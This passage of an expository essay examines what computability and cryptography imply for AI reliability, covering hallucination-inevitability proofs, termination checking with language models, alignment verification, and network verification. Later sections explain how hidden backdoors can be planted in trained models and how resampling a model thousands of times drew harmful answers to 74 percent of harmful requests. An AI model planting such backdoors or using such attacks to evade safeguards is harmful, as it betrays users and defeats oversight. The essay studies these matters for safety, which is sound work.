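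This finding partly reflects how he sorts the arguments. He treats a claim that language models lack a certain mechanism as a claim about learning unless there is a reason not to. He bases that choice on theorems that allow the network to be as large as necessary. But there are proven limits on what a network of fixed size can compute in one pass, so some of these arguments could equally be about what a network can represent.

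Guerzhoy also questions arguments that no feasible physical process could produce human-level language. Evolution produced people, so anyone who accepts such an argument must believe either that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or that P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has an efficient algorithm. He suggests that assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists do, may beg the question. But evolution's success is compatible with P ≠ NP, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases of an infinite family of problems, and evolution had to solve only one problem, which need not have been hard.

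An unproved claim about learnability can still be tested by training a model. Bender and Koller predicted in 2020 that GPT-2 could not complete the prompt "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained only on text could. Later that year, GPT-3 could do such sums. Guerzhoy offers two explanations. Models may not yet have been large enough to reach the limit Bender and Koller had in mind, or they may be able to learn something like a model of the world from text alone.

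## Does the proof that errors are inevitable say how often they occur?

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as a fact. A 2024 paper proved that, in a certain formal sense, no training method can eliminate hallucination, and many authors have since cited it as a basic limit on AI. The proof concerns how many inputs a model fails on, not how often people use those inputs, so it is compatible with almost any error rate, including a very low one.

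### A truth defined to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function that takes any finite text and returns another. A function f, the "ground truth", gives the only correct output for each input. The model trains on examples of f, and it hallucinates if, however much it trains, it still differs from f on at least one input. The proof is a diagonal argument.

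1. List the models, counting each model after each amount of training as a separate entry. An algorithm can produce such a list for all models that run in polynomial time, which include every current one.
2. List all possible inputs.
3. Define f on the first input as any text other than the first model's output. On the second input, choose a text that differs from the outputs of the first two models, and so on.
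4. Model number k is then wrong on input number k and on every later input, which makes infinitely many errors.

The table shows how this works for three models and three questions.

| | Is 7 odd? | What is 2 + 2? | What is the capital of France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | 4 | Paris |
| Model 2 | Yes | 4 | Lyon |
| Model 3 | No | 5 | Paris |
| A possible f | No | 3 | Rome |

Model 1 answers all three questions correctly by any ordinary standard, but this definition counts all three answers as hallucinations. The proof shows that there is a possible ground truth against which every model on the list hallucinates, but not that the actual truth about arithmetic or geography is such a ground truth.

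Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate too, because their formal world is part of the real one. This conclusion holds for one narrow kind of question. Any definite answer a model gives about a program like Charlesworth's D is false, and adding useless lines to D gives infinitely many such questions. But a model that replies "I don't know" makes no false claim. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a mismatch, the same as a false answer.

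The result also depends on allowing the truth to be any computable function. The paper's appendix proves that if the truth belongs to a known list of computable functions, such as all those computable in polynomial time, one training method eventually stops making errors. The method can use the first function on the list that fits every example so far. If the examples eventually cover every input, each wrong function ahead of the right one will fail on some example. This method would be too slow to use in practice, as would many of the procedures in these proofs.

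*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) infers from the theorem that models need external aids such as document search, because they cannot fully correct themselves. A source that always gave the correct value of f would prevent the errors. But a model combined with a fixed database is also a computable function, so the combination still makes errors for some other ground truth. Regardless of the theorem, document search is useful because it supplies facts that the model lacks.

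### Errors at every stage

*LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) makes the stronger claim that every stage of building and using a model, from collecting the training data to checking the finished answer, has a non-zero probability of producing a hallucination.

One of Banerjee and colleagues' arguments imitates Gödel. Suppose a model outputs the statement that there are true facts beyond those in its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, nothing in the data can verify it, and they count that as a hallucination too. But the statement is true, and there are excellent grounds for it, since no finite collection of data contains every correct sum. Incomplete data also need not cause mistakes. A pocket calculator, for example, adds correctly without containing a table of sums.

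Another argument uses the halting problem. Schuurmans showed that a language model with unlimited external memory can simulate any program. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every input, whether such a model will stop. Banerjee and colleagues infer that a model cannot predict what it will generate, so it can generate anything, including falsehoods.

It is a mistake to conclude that a program could output anything just because no algorithm can predict its output for every input. Suppose a program runs whatever program we give it and prints "finished" if that program stops. No algorithm can determine for every input whether it will print "finished", but it never prints anything else, and it prints "finished" only when that is true.

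Undecidability also doesn't give the probability of an error. Random sampling is a simpler reason to expect that probability to be above zero, but the chance of sampling a bad token can be extremely small, and operators can turn random sampling off.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their claims with a single prompt, which they gave to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It asks for a five-word sentence, with "Exactly five more words left" in front of it, a similar count of ten in front of that, and so on for as long as possible. The sequence never ends, so no person or machine could write it out. We can therefore infer little from the models' failure about how they handle ordinary questions.

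Banerjee and colleagues advise people to know the risks, apply their own common sense and expertise, and use models to extend human thought instead of replacing it. They accept that better models may hallucinate less often, and they call for benchmarks that measure the effect of countermeasures. The advice is reasonable, but how much checking is worthwhile depends on how often a model is wrong, and their proofs don't provide that number.

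### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the theorem by showing that a single ground truth can make every computable language model fail on infinitely many inputs. But they also prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as anyone likes.

These results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all the questions people ask are input number 1, a quarter are input number 2, an eighth are input number 3, and so on. There are infinitely many inputs from number 21 onwards, but together they make up only 1/2^20 of the questions, or about one in a million. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, model number 21 is certain to fail on every input from number 21 onwards, but it may get the first 20 right.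 If it does, it answers only about one in a million questions wrongly, even though it fails on infinitely many inputs.

With a different ground truth, a model might also fail on only one input and still be wrong half the time, if that input were number 1.

Real questions are much more varied than this. But for any probability distribution over a list of inputs, the inputs after some point in the list have a combined probability below one in a million.

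Whether such a small probability is negligible depends on the use. Suzuki and colleagues compare these errors to failures in data compression, where engineers accept a scheme that fails on a huge number of possible messages if those messages almost never occur. A chatbot that answered a billion questions a day with this error rate would still make about 1,000 mistakes a day, which might be acceptable if the questions were about recipes but not if they were about drug doses.

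### How much data does the guarantee require?

The guarantee that Suzuki and colleagues prove has these conditions:

- The training questions are independent random samples from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (A question can have several acceptable answers. For the continuum hypothesis, one is that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it.)
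- There is enough training data.
- To calculate in advance how much is enough, we need to know roughly how long the questions are, in the form of a limit on the share that exceed any given length.

If the last condition fails, the error probability still falls as the data grow, but nobody can say beforehand when it will be low enough. The theorem requires no knowledge of grammar or meaning, and it holds even if the ground truth is not computable.

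The proof uses a simple training method called Rote Memorizer. It stores every question with its answer, repeats the answer when the same question comes up again, and otherwise returns a blank. After enough random samples, it has probably stored nearly all the questions that are likely to come up.

To calculate the amount of data, let A be the number of characters in the alphabet, and let q be the largest share of questions that could be longer than n characters. We choose n so that q is less than half the error rate we will accept, and also less than half the risk we will accept of drawing an unlucky training sample. The following number of examples is then enough:

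m = (A^(n+1) / q) × ln(A^(n+1) / 2q)

Suppose the alphabet has 26 letters and a space, and we accept an error rate of 1 percent and a 1 percent risk of an unlucky sample. If at most 0.4 percent of questions are longer than 20 characters ("who wrote hamlet" has 16), the formula gives about 2 × 10^34 examples. If the cutoff is 100 characters, it gives about 3 × 10^149, while the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Nobody could ever collect this much data. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, or roughly 10^13.

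Suzuki and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions no training method can do much better in the worst case. If the answers follow no pattern, the ones a model has seen don't help it with the rest. Real answers usually do follow patterns, so a model that has learned to add doesn't need to have seen every sum. Suzuki and colleagues therefore stress that their formula is not an estimate of what real models need. It gives such large numbers because it allows any ground truth, as does the theorem they are responding to.

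Their result shows that failing on infinitely many inputs does not imply any minimum error rate, but it is not evidence that a real model's error rate will be low. The condition about the training questions is also unrealistic, because people's questions change over time and some users deliberately look for unusual inputs.

### Rare facts and rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a statistical explanation of errors that does yield error rates. It shows that the usual training objectives produce errors even if the training text contains none.

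Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a reasonably well-calibrated model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

The reasoning uses a statistical method that also goes back to Turing. The share of items that appear only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of the 1,000 mentions of birthdays in a training text are for people whose birthday appears only once, about 20 percent of further mentions would be for people whose birthday the text never gives. A model that has learned to write like its training text will supply dates for such people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong because there are 365 dates to choose from.

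This theory also defines truth differently from ordinary usage. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The difference matters little for birthdays.

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats declining to answer. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and a model would do best by answering only when it was more than 50 percent confident. Kalai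 and colleagues propose changing the scoring of mainstream tests in this way.

Their account predicts that models will make more errors about facts that are rare in their training text, and will guess less if their training penalises wrong answers. These predictions could turn out to be false, but the theorem by Xu and colleagues would hold either way.

### Measured rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses such a penalty in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test that consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A correct answer raises the score, a wrong one lowers it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it doesn't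 have the answer. The table gives the rates for some models in autumn 2026. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its other scores.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a very small model | – | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Maximum | About 57% |

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so a low rate does not mean that a model knows a lot. A model can also have a high rate when most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12 percent. It declines or only partly answers the other 9 percent or so. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57 percent (12 of the 21 percent it doesn't answer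 correctly), even though it gives more than six correct answers for every wrong one.

These rates can change quickly. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 percent then, and about a year later Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4 percent. The newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

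The theorem by Xu and colleagues applies equally to all these models, so it cannot explain why one guesses about fourteen times as often as another. It also does not rule out a perfect score, because a lookup table could answer all of the test's finitely many questions.

The spread in error rates fits better with the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which the rate depends on a model's training data and what its training rewards. The support is weak because developers have not published enough about how they trained their models to show what caused the differences. A stronger test would be to train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for wrong answers, and compare how often each version guesses.

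## Can undecidable failures be detected in practice?

Tests like these measure how often a model errs on a sample of questions. For some failures, people want stronger assurance, such as that a program never freezes or that an AI system never takes a forbidden action. Turing and Rice proved that no algorithm can answer such questions correctly for every program. But software engineers only need answers for the programs they have, and they routinely get them.

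### One system or infinitely many

Any yes-or-no question about one fixed system is decidable, including whether a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem ever halts. If the question is "Will this AI system ever take a forbidden action?", then either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. This doesn't help anyone who wants the answer, because nobody knows which program is correct.

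Undecidability never makes a question about one particular system hard. The system may be too complicated to analyse, or the usual axioms may not settle the question, as with the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory. Anyone who claims either of these has to show that it holds for the system in question.

A method that has to work on many systems can avoid the theorems by covering only a restricted family of them. For example, halting is decidable for Turing machines with two states and two symbols, according to *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015). A method can also answer "unknown" in some cases, but it is useful only if it does so rarely.

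A third option is to confirm only one of the two answers, which is possible for any semi-decidable question. If a program prints a forbidden word on some input, running it on all inputs side by side will eventually reveal this. But if the failure is freezing, running the program cannot confirm it, because a program that has been busy for an hour may stop a minute later. Showing that it never stops takes some kind of proof.

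### How termination tools work

To prove that a loop always stops, tools look for a ranking function, a quantity that falls in every round of the loop and cannot fall forever. *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop with two integers, x and y, that can start at any value. While x is above 0, the loop subtracts y from x and then adds 1 to y. If x starts at 5 and y at −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2 and −2, and the loop stops.

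Since x can rise at first, x itself is not a ranking function, and Li and colleagues show that no formula of the form ax + by + c is one either. An argument in two phases works. While y is zero or negative, −y is at least 0 and falls by 1 in each round, so this phase must end. From then on y is positive, so x falls by at least 1 in each round until it is no longer above 0. The loop therefore stops from every starting point. (The argument ignores the fact that a real computer's numbers overflow when they get too large, which programmers usually check separately.)

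Every program that always stops and makes no arbitrary choices has a ranking function, such as the number of rounds it has left. But finding one is as hard in general as the halting problem, so tools search only for certain kinds, such as linear formulas or short sequences of them. If none fits, the tool may return "unknown" even though the program always stops.

To prove that a program can run forever, a tool looks for a set of states that the program can enter and never leave. For example, if a loop's counter reaches 0 and each further round leaves it at 0, the loop never ends. Such a cycle is easy to check once found.

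### Language models and the halting problem

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested whether language models could do the work of these tools. They used 2,328 programs in the language C from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for software verification tools. About a third of the programs can run forever on some input. The competition's scoring punishes wrong answers heavily:

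| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" | 2 |
| Correct "does not terminate", with a valid proof | 1 |
| Correct "does not terminate", without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrong "does not terminate" | −16 |
| Wrong "terminates" | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the answer is more than 94 percent likely to be right. Sultan and colleagues therefore asked each model about the same program many times. They drew ten of its answers and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed.

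OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 points this way and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third in the competition, behind a tool called PROTON. Withholding doubtful answers helped the weaker models most. For example, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 225 points with single answers and 2,895 with the vote.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When a model answered that a program could run forever, it also had to describe the endless cycle as a graph, which an established tool then checked. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave this answer, about 41 percent of their answers came with a valid proof, and the share was lower for the other models. The graph format may be part of the difficulty. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better when it could instead state which inputs make the program run forever.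 A model needed no proof when it answered "terminates", so most of the points were for accurate prediction. A prediction may be enough for a programmer looking for bugs, but it is not a guarantee. The models also did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once.

Li and colleagues got both accuracy and proof by combining a newer model with a checker. In their system, RAINFALL, a language model proposes a ranking function by adding statements to the program. Other software then checks that the model has not altered the original program and that the added statements are true and cover everything a ranking function needs. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and tries again. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the 2026 competition's termination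 category. With GPT-5.5, it proved termination for more programs in less time.

A bad suggestion from the model wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, as long as the checking software is correct. RAINFALL returns "unknown" for programs it cannot prove will stop. It never reports that a program runs forever, and all 358 test programs do stop, so these results do not measure how well newer models find infinite loops.

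None of this conflicts with Turing's theorem. For any such combination of model and checker, someone could write a program like Charlesworth's D on which it fails, but SV-COMP is not made up of programs written to make one particular tool fail.

### Are hard programs rare?

Programs with unpredictable halting may be rare, which could explain these results. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved that they are rare in one sense. A fast algorithm decides halting for almost all Turing machines of a common type, meaning that the share of n-state machines it can handle approaches 100 percent as n grows.

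In this type of machine, the tape has a left end and continues forever to the right. The machine starts at the left end. If it tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends.

1. Choose the machine's table of rules at random. Each time the machine enters a state it has not been in before, its next move is equally likely to be left or right, so at first it wanders like someone who tosses a coin before every step.
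2. By a theorem of George Pólya, such a random walk eventually falls off the left end with probability 1.
3. With enough states, the machine is very unlikely to return to an old state before this happens.

The algorithm runs a machine for at most n steps. If the machine halts or runs off the end of its tape before repeating a state, the algorithm reports whether it halts. Otherwise, the algorithm returns no answer.

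So almost every machine of this type crashes soon after it starts, and those are the machines the algorithm handles. The proof fails under an equally common definition, in which the tape has no left end. For that type, Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether halting is decidable even for a majority of machines. They could show it only for the about 13.5 percent whose rules contain no instruction to halt. They similarly warn that if texts with syntax errors count as programs that do nothing, then almost every program in an ordinary programming language does nothing.

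The theorem therefore doesn't explain why tools do well on real software. Programmers don't choose their programs at random, and they usually have a reason to expect that a loop will stop. That reason is often close to a ranking function.

### Rice's theorem and alignment

Several authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) define alignment using a judge program that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. An AI system is aligned if the judge would accept all its outputs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can determine for every AI program whether it is aligned in this sense.

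The undecidability result does apply to AI systems, but Melo and colleagues stress that it concerns arbitrary ones. A company only has to verify the system it plans to release, and it can choose what kind of system to build.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* concludes more broadly from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a system that can run any program can still be predictable in some respects. The program described earlier, for example, never prints anything except "finished".

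Gumbau Mezquita argues that even if AI is restricted to finite machines, an algorithm may be able to certify safety on one fixed machine but not across all possible finite machines. He relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent a computer of limited size and everything it does.

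Trakhtenbrot's theorem, though, covers an infinite family of statements. Whether one safety statement about one program holds on all finite machines is a single question, which may have an easy proof. For example, programmers have proved that standard sorting methods correctly sort lists of any finite length, which covers infinitely many cases.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers AI systems that rewrite themselves. He uses Rice's theorem again to prove that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next update will keep it safe. He infers that an algorithm can certify a system's continued safety only if the system eventually stops changing.

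The theorem is correct, but the inference from it is not. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always gives an answer and never answers 13, and suppose each update adds 1 to all its answers. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that always answers 12 is safe only until its next update. But a program that always answers 14 will later answer 15, then 16, and so on. It never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that it will never answer 13, because its answers only increase.

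### Systems built to be verifiable

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. Programmers already do something similar when they use a language in which the number of times a loop repeats must be fixed before it starts. Every program in such a language stops, so nobody has to analyse each one, but some useful programs cannot be written in it.

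Melo and colleagues also suggest putting the judge between the AI system and the user. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends a harmless stock reply instead. This guarantees that the judge accepts everything the user sees, whatever the network outputs, provided that the network and the judge always finish running. The guarantee covers only what the judge checks, and they acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice is writing a judge that captures what people want.

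*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, points out that when an agent runs a model in a loop, a judge of single outputs gives no guarantee about the agent as a whole, and the loop may never end. It recommends limiting the number of steps and argues that alignment becomes decidable once a system is certain to halt.

Even if a system always halts, its failures can be undecidable when its inputs can be of any length. For any program P, we can write a second program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints a forbidden word if P has stopped by then. The second program halts on every input, but it prints the forbidden word on some input exactly when P halts. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every P, whether the second program ever prints the word. Melo and colleagues are right about systems that always halt and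 have a maximum input length, because an algorithm could try every input.

Trying every input is rarely practical. A suggested limit on the work is about 2^80 steps, which would take one computer about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

### Verifying actual networks

Researchers can verify some trained networks without trying every input. They typically check whether an image classifier keeps its answer if every colour value in a particular photograph changes by a small amount. A tool either proves that no such change alters the answer or finds one that does, called a counterexample.

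The question is decidable for the simple networks described earlier, whose units replace negative values with zero. Each unit is either on or off, and once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But a network with 300 units has 2^300 combinations of on and off units, or about 10^90.

The general verification problem is also NP-hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how to turn a logical formula into a network with one input for each true-or-false variable. The network can produce a certain output only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also determine whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

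Tools avoid most of the combinations by calculating ranges. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, the result lies between 1 and 4, so the unit is always on and there is only one case to consider. But the ranges can be too wide. If two units always output the same number between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The tool can then split the problem into two cases, one with the number between 0 and 0.5 and the other with it between 0.5 and 1. Each case allows only −0.5 to 0.5. The tool keeps splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time.

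The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong one. The winner in 2026, a tool called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table shows some of its results.

| Networks | Number of weights | Questions | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
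| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| A large image classifier, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The collision-warning networks have 300 units each, and the time limit was about two minutes per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days to answer and some runs never finished. Four tools also solved all 100 problems derived from logical formulas with up to 100 variables, so NP-hardness did not prevent success on these examples. The competition's second-place tool, vibecheck, took its developers two months to create with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

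A larger network is not always harder to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, but the tool settled all the questions about it. Transformers are harder to verify partly because attention multiplies and rescales values in ways that simple ranges describe poorly. To make verification feasible, the transformer questions use networks with only two or three layers, which classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The questions also leave out images that a basic method could verify easily. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions, and nobody found a counterexample. But images with known counterexamples were removed beforehand, so the test's designers warn that it may not expose a faulty verifier.

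That warning matters because verification tools have bugs too. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results (or missing counterexamples) for the tool in fourth place and one for the winner. A counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for a claim that none exists. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof of such claims that other software can check. Rounding can also cause errors. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, while a computer rounds at every step, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs when a result is very close to the boundary.

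Networks can also be trained to make verification easier, but this makes them less accurate. One such network, trained to recognise ten kinds of object, correctly classified 57 percent of ordinary images. For 35 percent of images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's correct answer would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

The sentence classifiers show how far these methods are from verifying a language model. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network then classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The tools checked only the tiny network. For each sentence, the designers collected paraphrases and drew a box around their lists of numbers, and the tools tried to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. They succeeded for 418 boxes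 and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof may not cover a paraphrase that nobody collected, because its list may lie outside the box.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only submit prompts to a language model and read the replies. To guarantee a property of all prompts up to a given length, the verifier must in the worst case try every one, because any prompt it skips could be the one that fails. There are far too many prompts for this to be practical. The paper recommends proving properties of structured sets of inputs instead, such as all prompts that fit a certain pattern. For instance, a bank might want a guarantee about every request of the form "Transfer [amount] to [name]", though this would not cover requests phrased differently.

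## Can a decidable failure still escape detection?

A failure of a language model can be decidable simply because an algorithm could try every prompt up to the maximum length. The table shows how quickly this becomes impractical as prompts get longer, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a computer that tests a million prompts per second.

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time to try them all |
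|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 10^10 | About 3 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10^20 | 3 million years |
| 10 tokens | 10^50 | 3 × 10^36 years |

Ten tokens make one short sentence, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

Verification tools can check small networks without an exhaustive search, and better tools might do the same for language models. However, if modern cryptography is secure, no fast method can find every fault in every network.

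### Faults hidden by cryptography

A bank might pay another company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that responds to a secret key. Anyone with the key could get a loan approved by making tiny changes to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The bank can check the network's accuracy on past applications, but random checks miss faults that affect only very rare inputs.

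Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They prove that the company's ability to hide a backdoor depends on what the bank can inspect. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any network. No efficient algorithm can then find an application on which the altered network and the original disagree. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

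If the bank can also read the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, those that learn from fixed random features of the input and those with a single hidden layer. No efficient algorithm can tell a network of either kind with a backdoor from one that the company trained honestly.

"Efficient" here means running in polynomial time. The proofs assume that certain problems, such as forging a signature, are too hard for efficient algorithms. Everyday cryptography relies on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them. Someone with unlimited time could find where the altered network differs from the original by running both on every possible application. The difference is therefore decidable, even though no practical test finds it.

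*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result about readable weights to many deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. The backdoor gives access to pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Exhaustive search would find such pairs, but no efficient search can. Honestly trained versions of these networks also have such pairs, so finding one would be little evidence that the trainer had planted a backdoor.

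Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the backdoor. They add that a 2024 construction for language models relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far from practical. So these results do not show that a language model trained in the usual way could hide a backdoor from someone who reads its weights.

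Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data cannot use cryptography to hide the rule that determines which inputs trigger the fault. If the network can learn this rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the network cannot learn it either.

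Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The theorem assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the fault, and such examples may be hard to get. It also applies to reconstructing the rule, not to detecting that a backdoor exists.

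### Defences that do not require finding the fault

A defender can sometimes remove a fault without finding it. Suppose a program should multiply any number from 0 to 99 by 7 and keep the last two digits, but an attacker has made it give wrong answers for five of the hundred numbers, including 30. We don't know which five. To get the right answer for 30, we choose a random number, such as 45, and ask the program about 75 and 45. It answers 25 and 15, and the difference is 10, which is correct because 7 × 30 = 210. (All sums and differences also keep only the last two digits.)

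Each of the two questions is equally likely to be about any of the hundred numbers, so each has a 5 percent chance of a wrong answer. The difference is therefore right at least 90 percent of the time. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

This works because the right answers follow a simple rule. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows of such a rule for correct replies to questions in ordinary language.

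Another approach is to wait until someone uses the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who examines each input as it arrives and has to flag the one that triggers the fault. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defence exists if the network's function belongs to a class that can be learned efficiently from examples. Essentially, the defender learns what the output should be and compares it with the actual output. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Trained language models may be a much narrower class, so neither result determines whether an efficient defence exists for them.

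### What a clean test establishes

Most tests measure how often a system fails on a random sample of inputs rather than trying to rule out every fault. The number of possible inputs doesn't matter for that measurement.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it receives, and we test it on N inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN) when p is small. This equals 5 percent when pN = ln 20, or about 3, so if the failure rate were above about 3/N, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in N tests. After N independent tests with no failures, we can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

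After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A system with that failure rate would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to three failures in a billion uses, we would need a billion clean trials. We would also have to notice every failure. If the software that grades the answers misses half the failures, the bound after N clean trials doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

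Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a more cautious version of this calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They assumed that an automated audit of about 700,000 responses would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. They obtained a bound of 0.00286 percent, about 20/N instead of 3/N, by allowing for up to ten new kinds and a 5 percent risk of missing any of them. The audit found no new kinds, but one with a rate just below the bound could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses.

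### When the bound does not hold

The rule of three applies only if the inputs in use are drawn at random from the same source as the test inputs. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, and one who has the key to a backdoor can trigger the fault every time, even if random tests would practically never find it.

An attacker without a key can send the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. When the model always picked its most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

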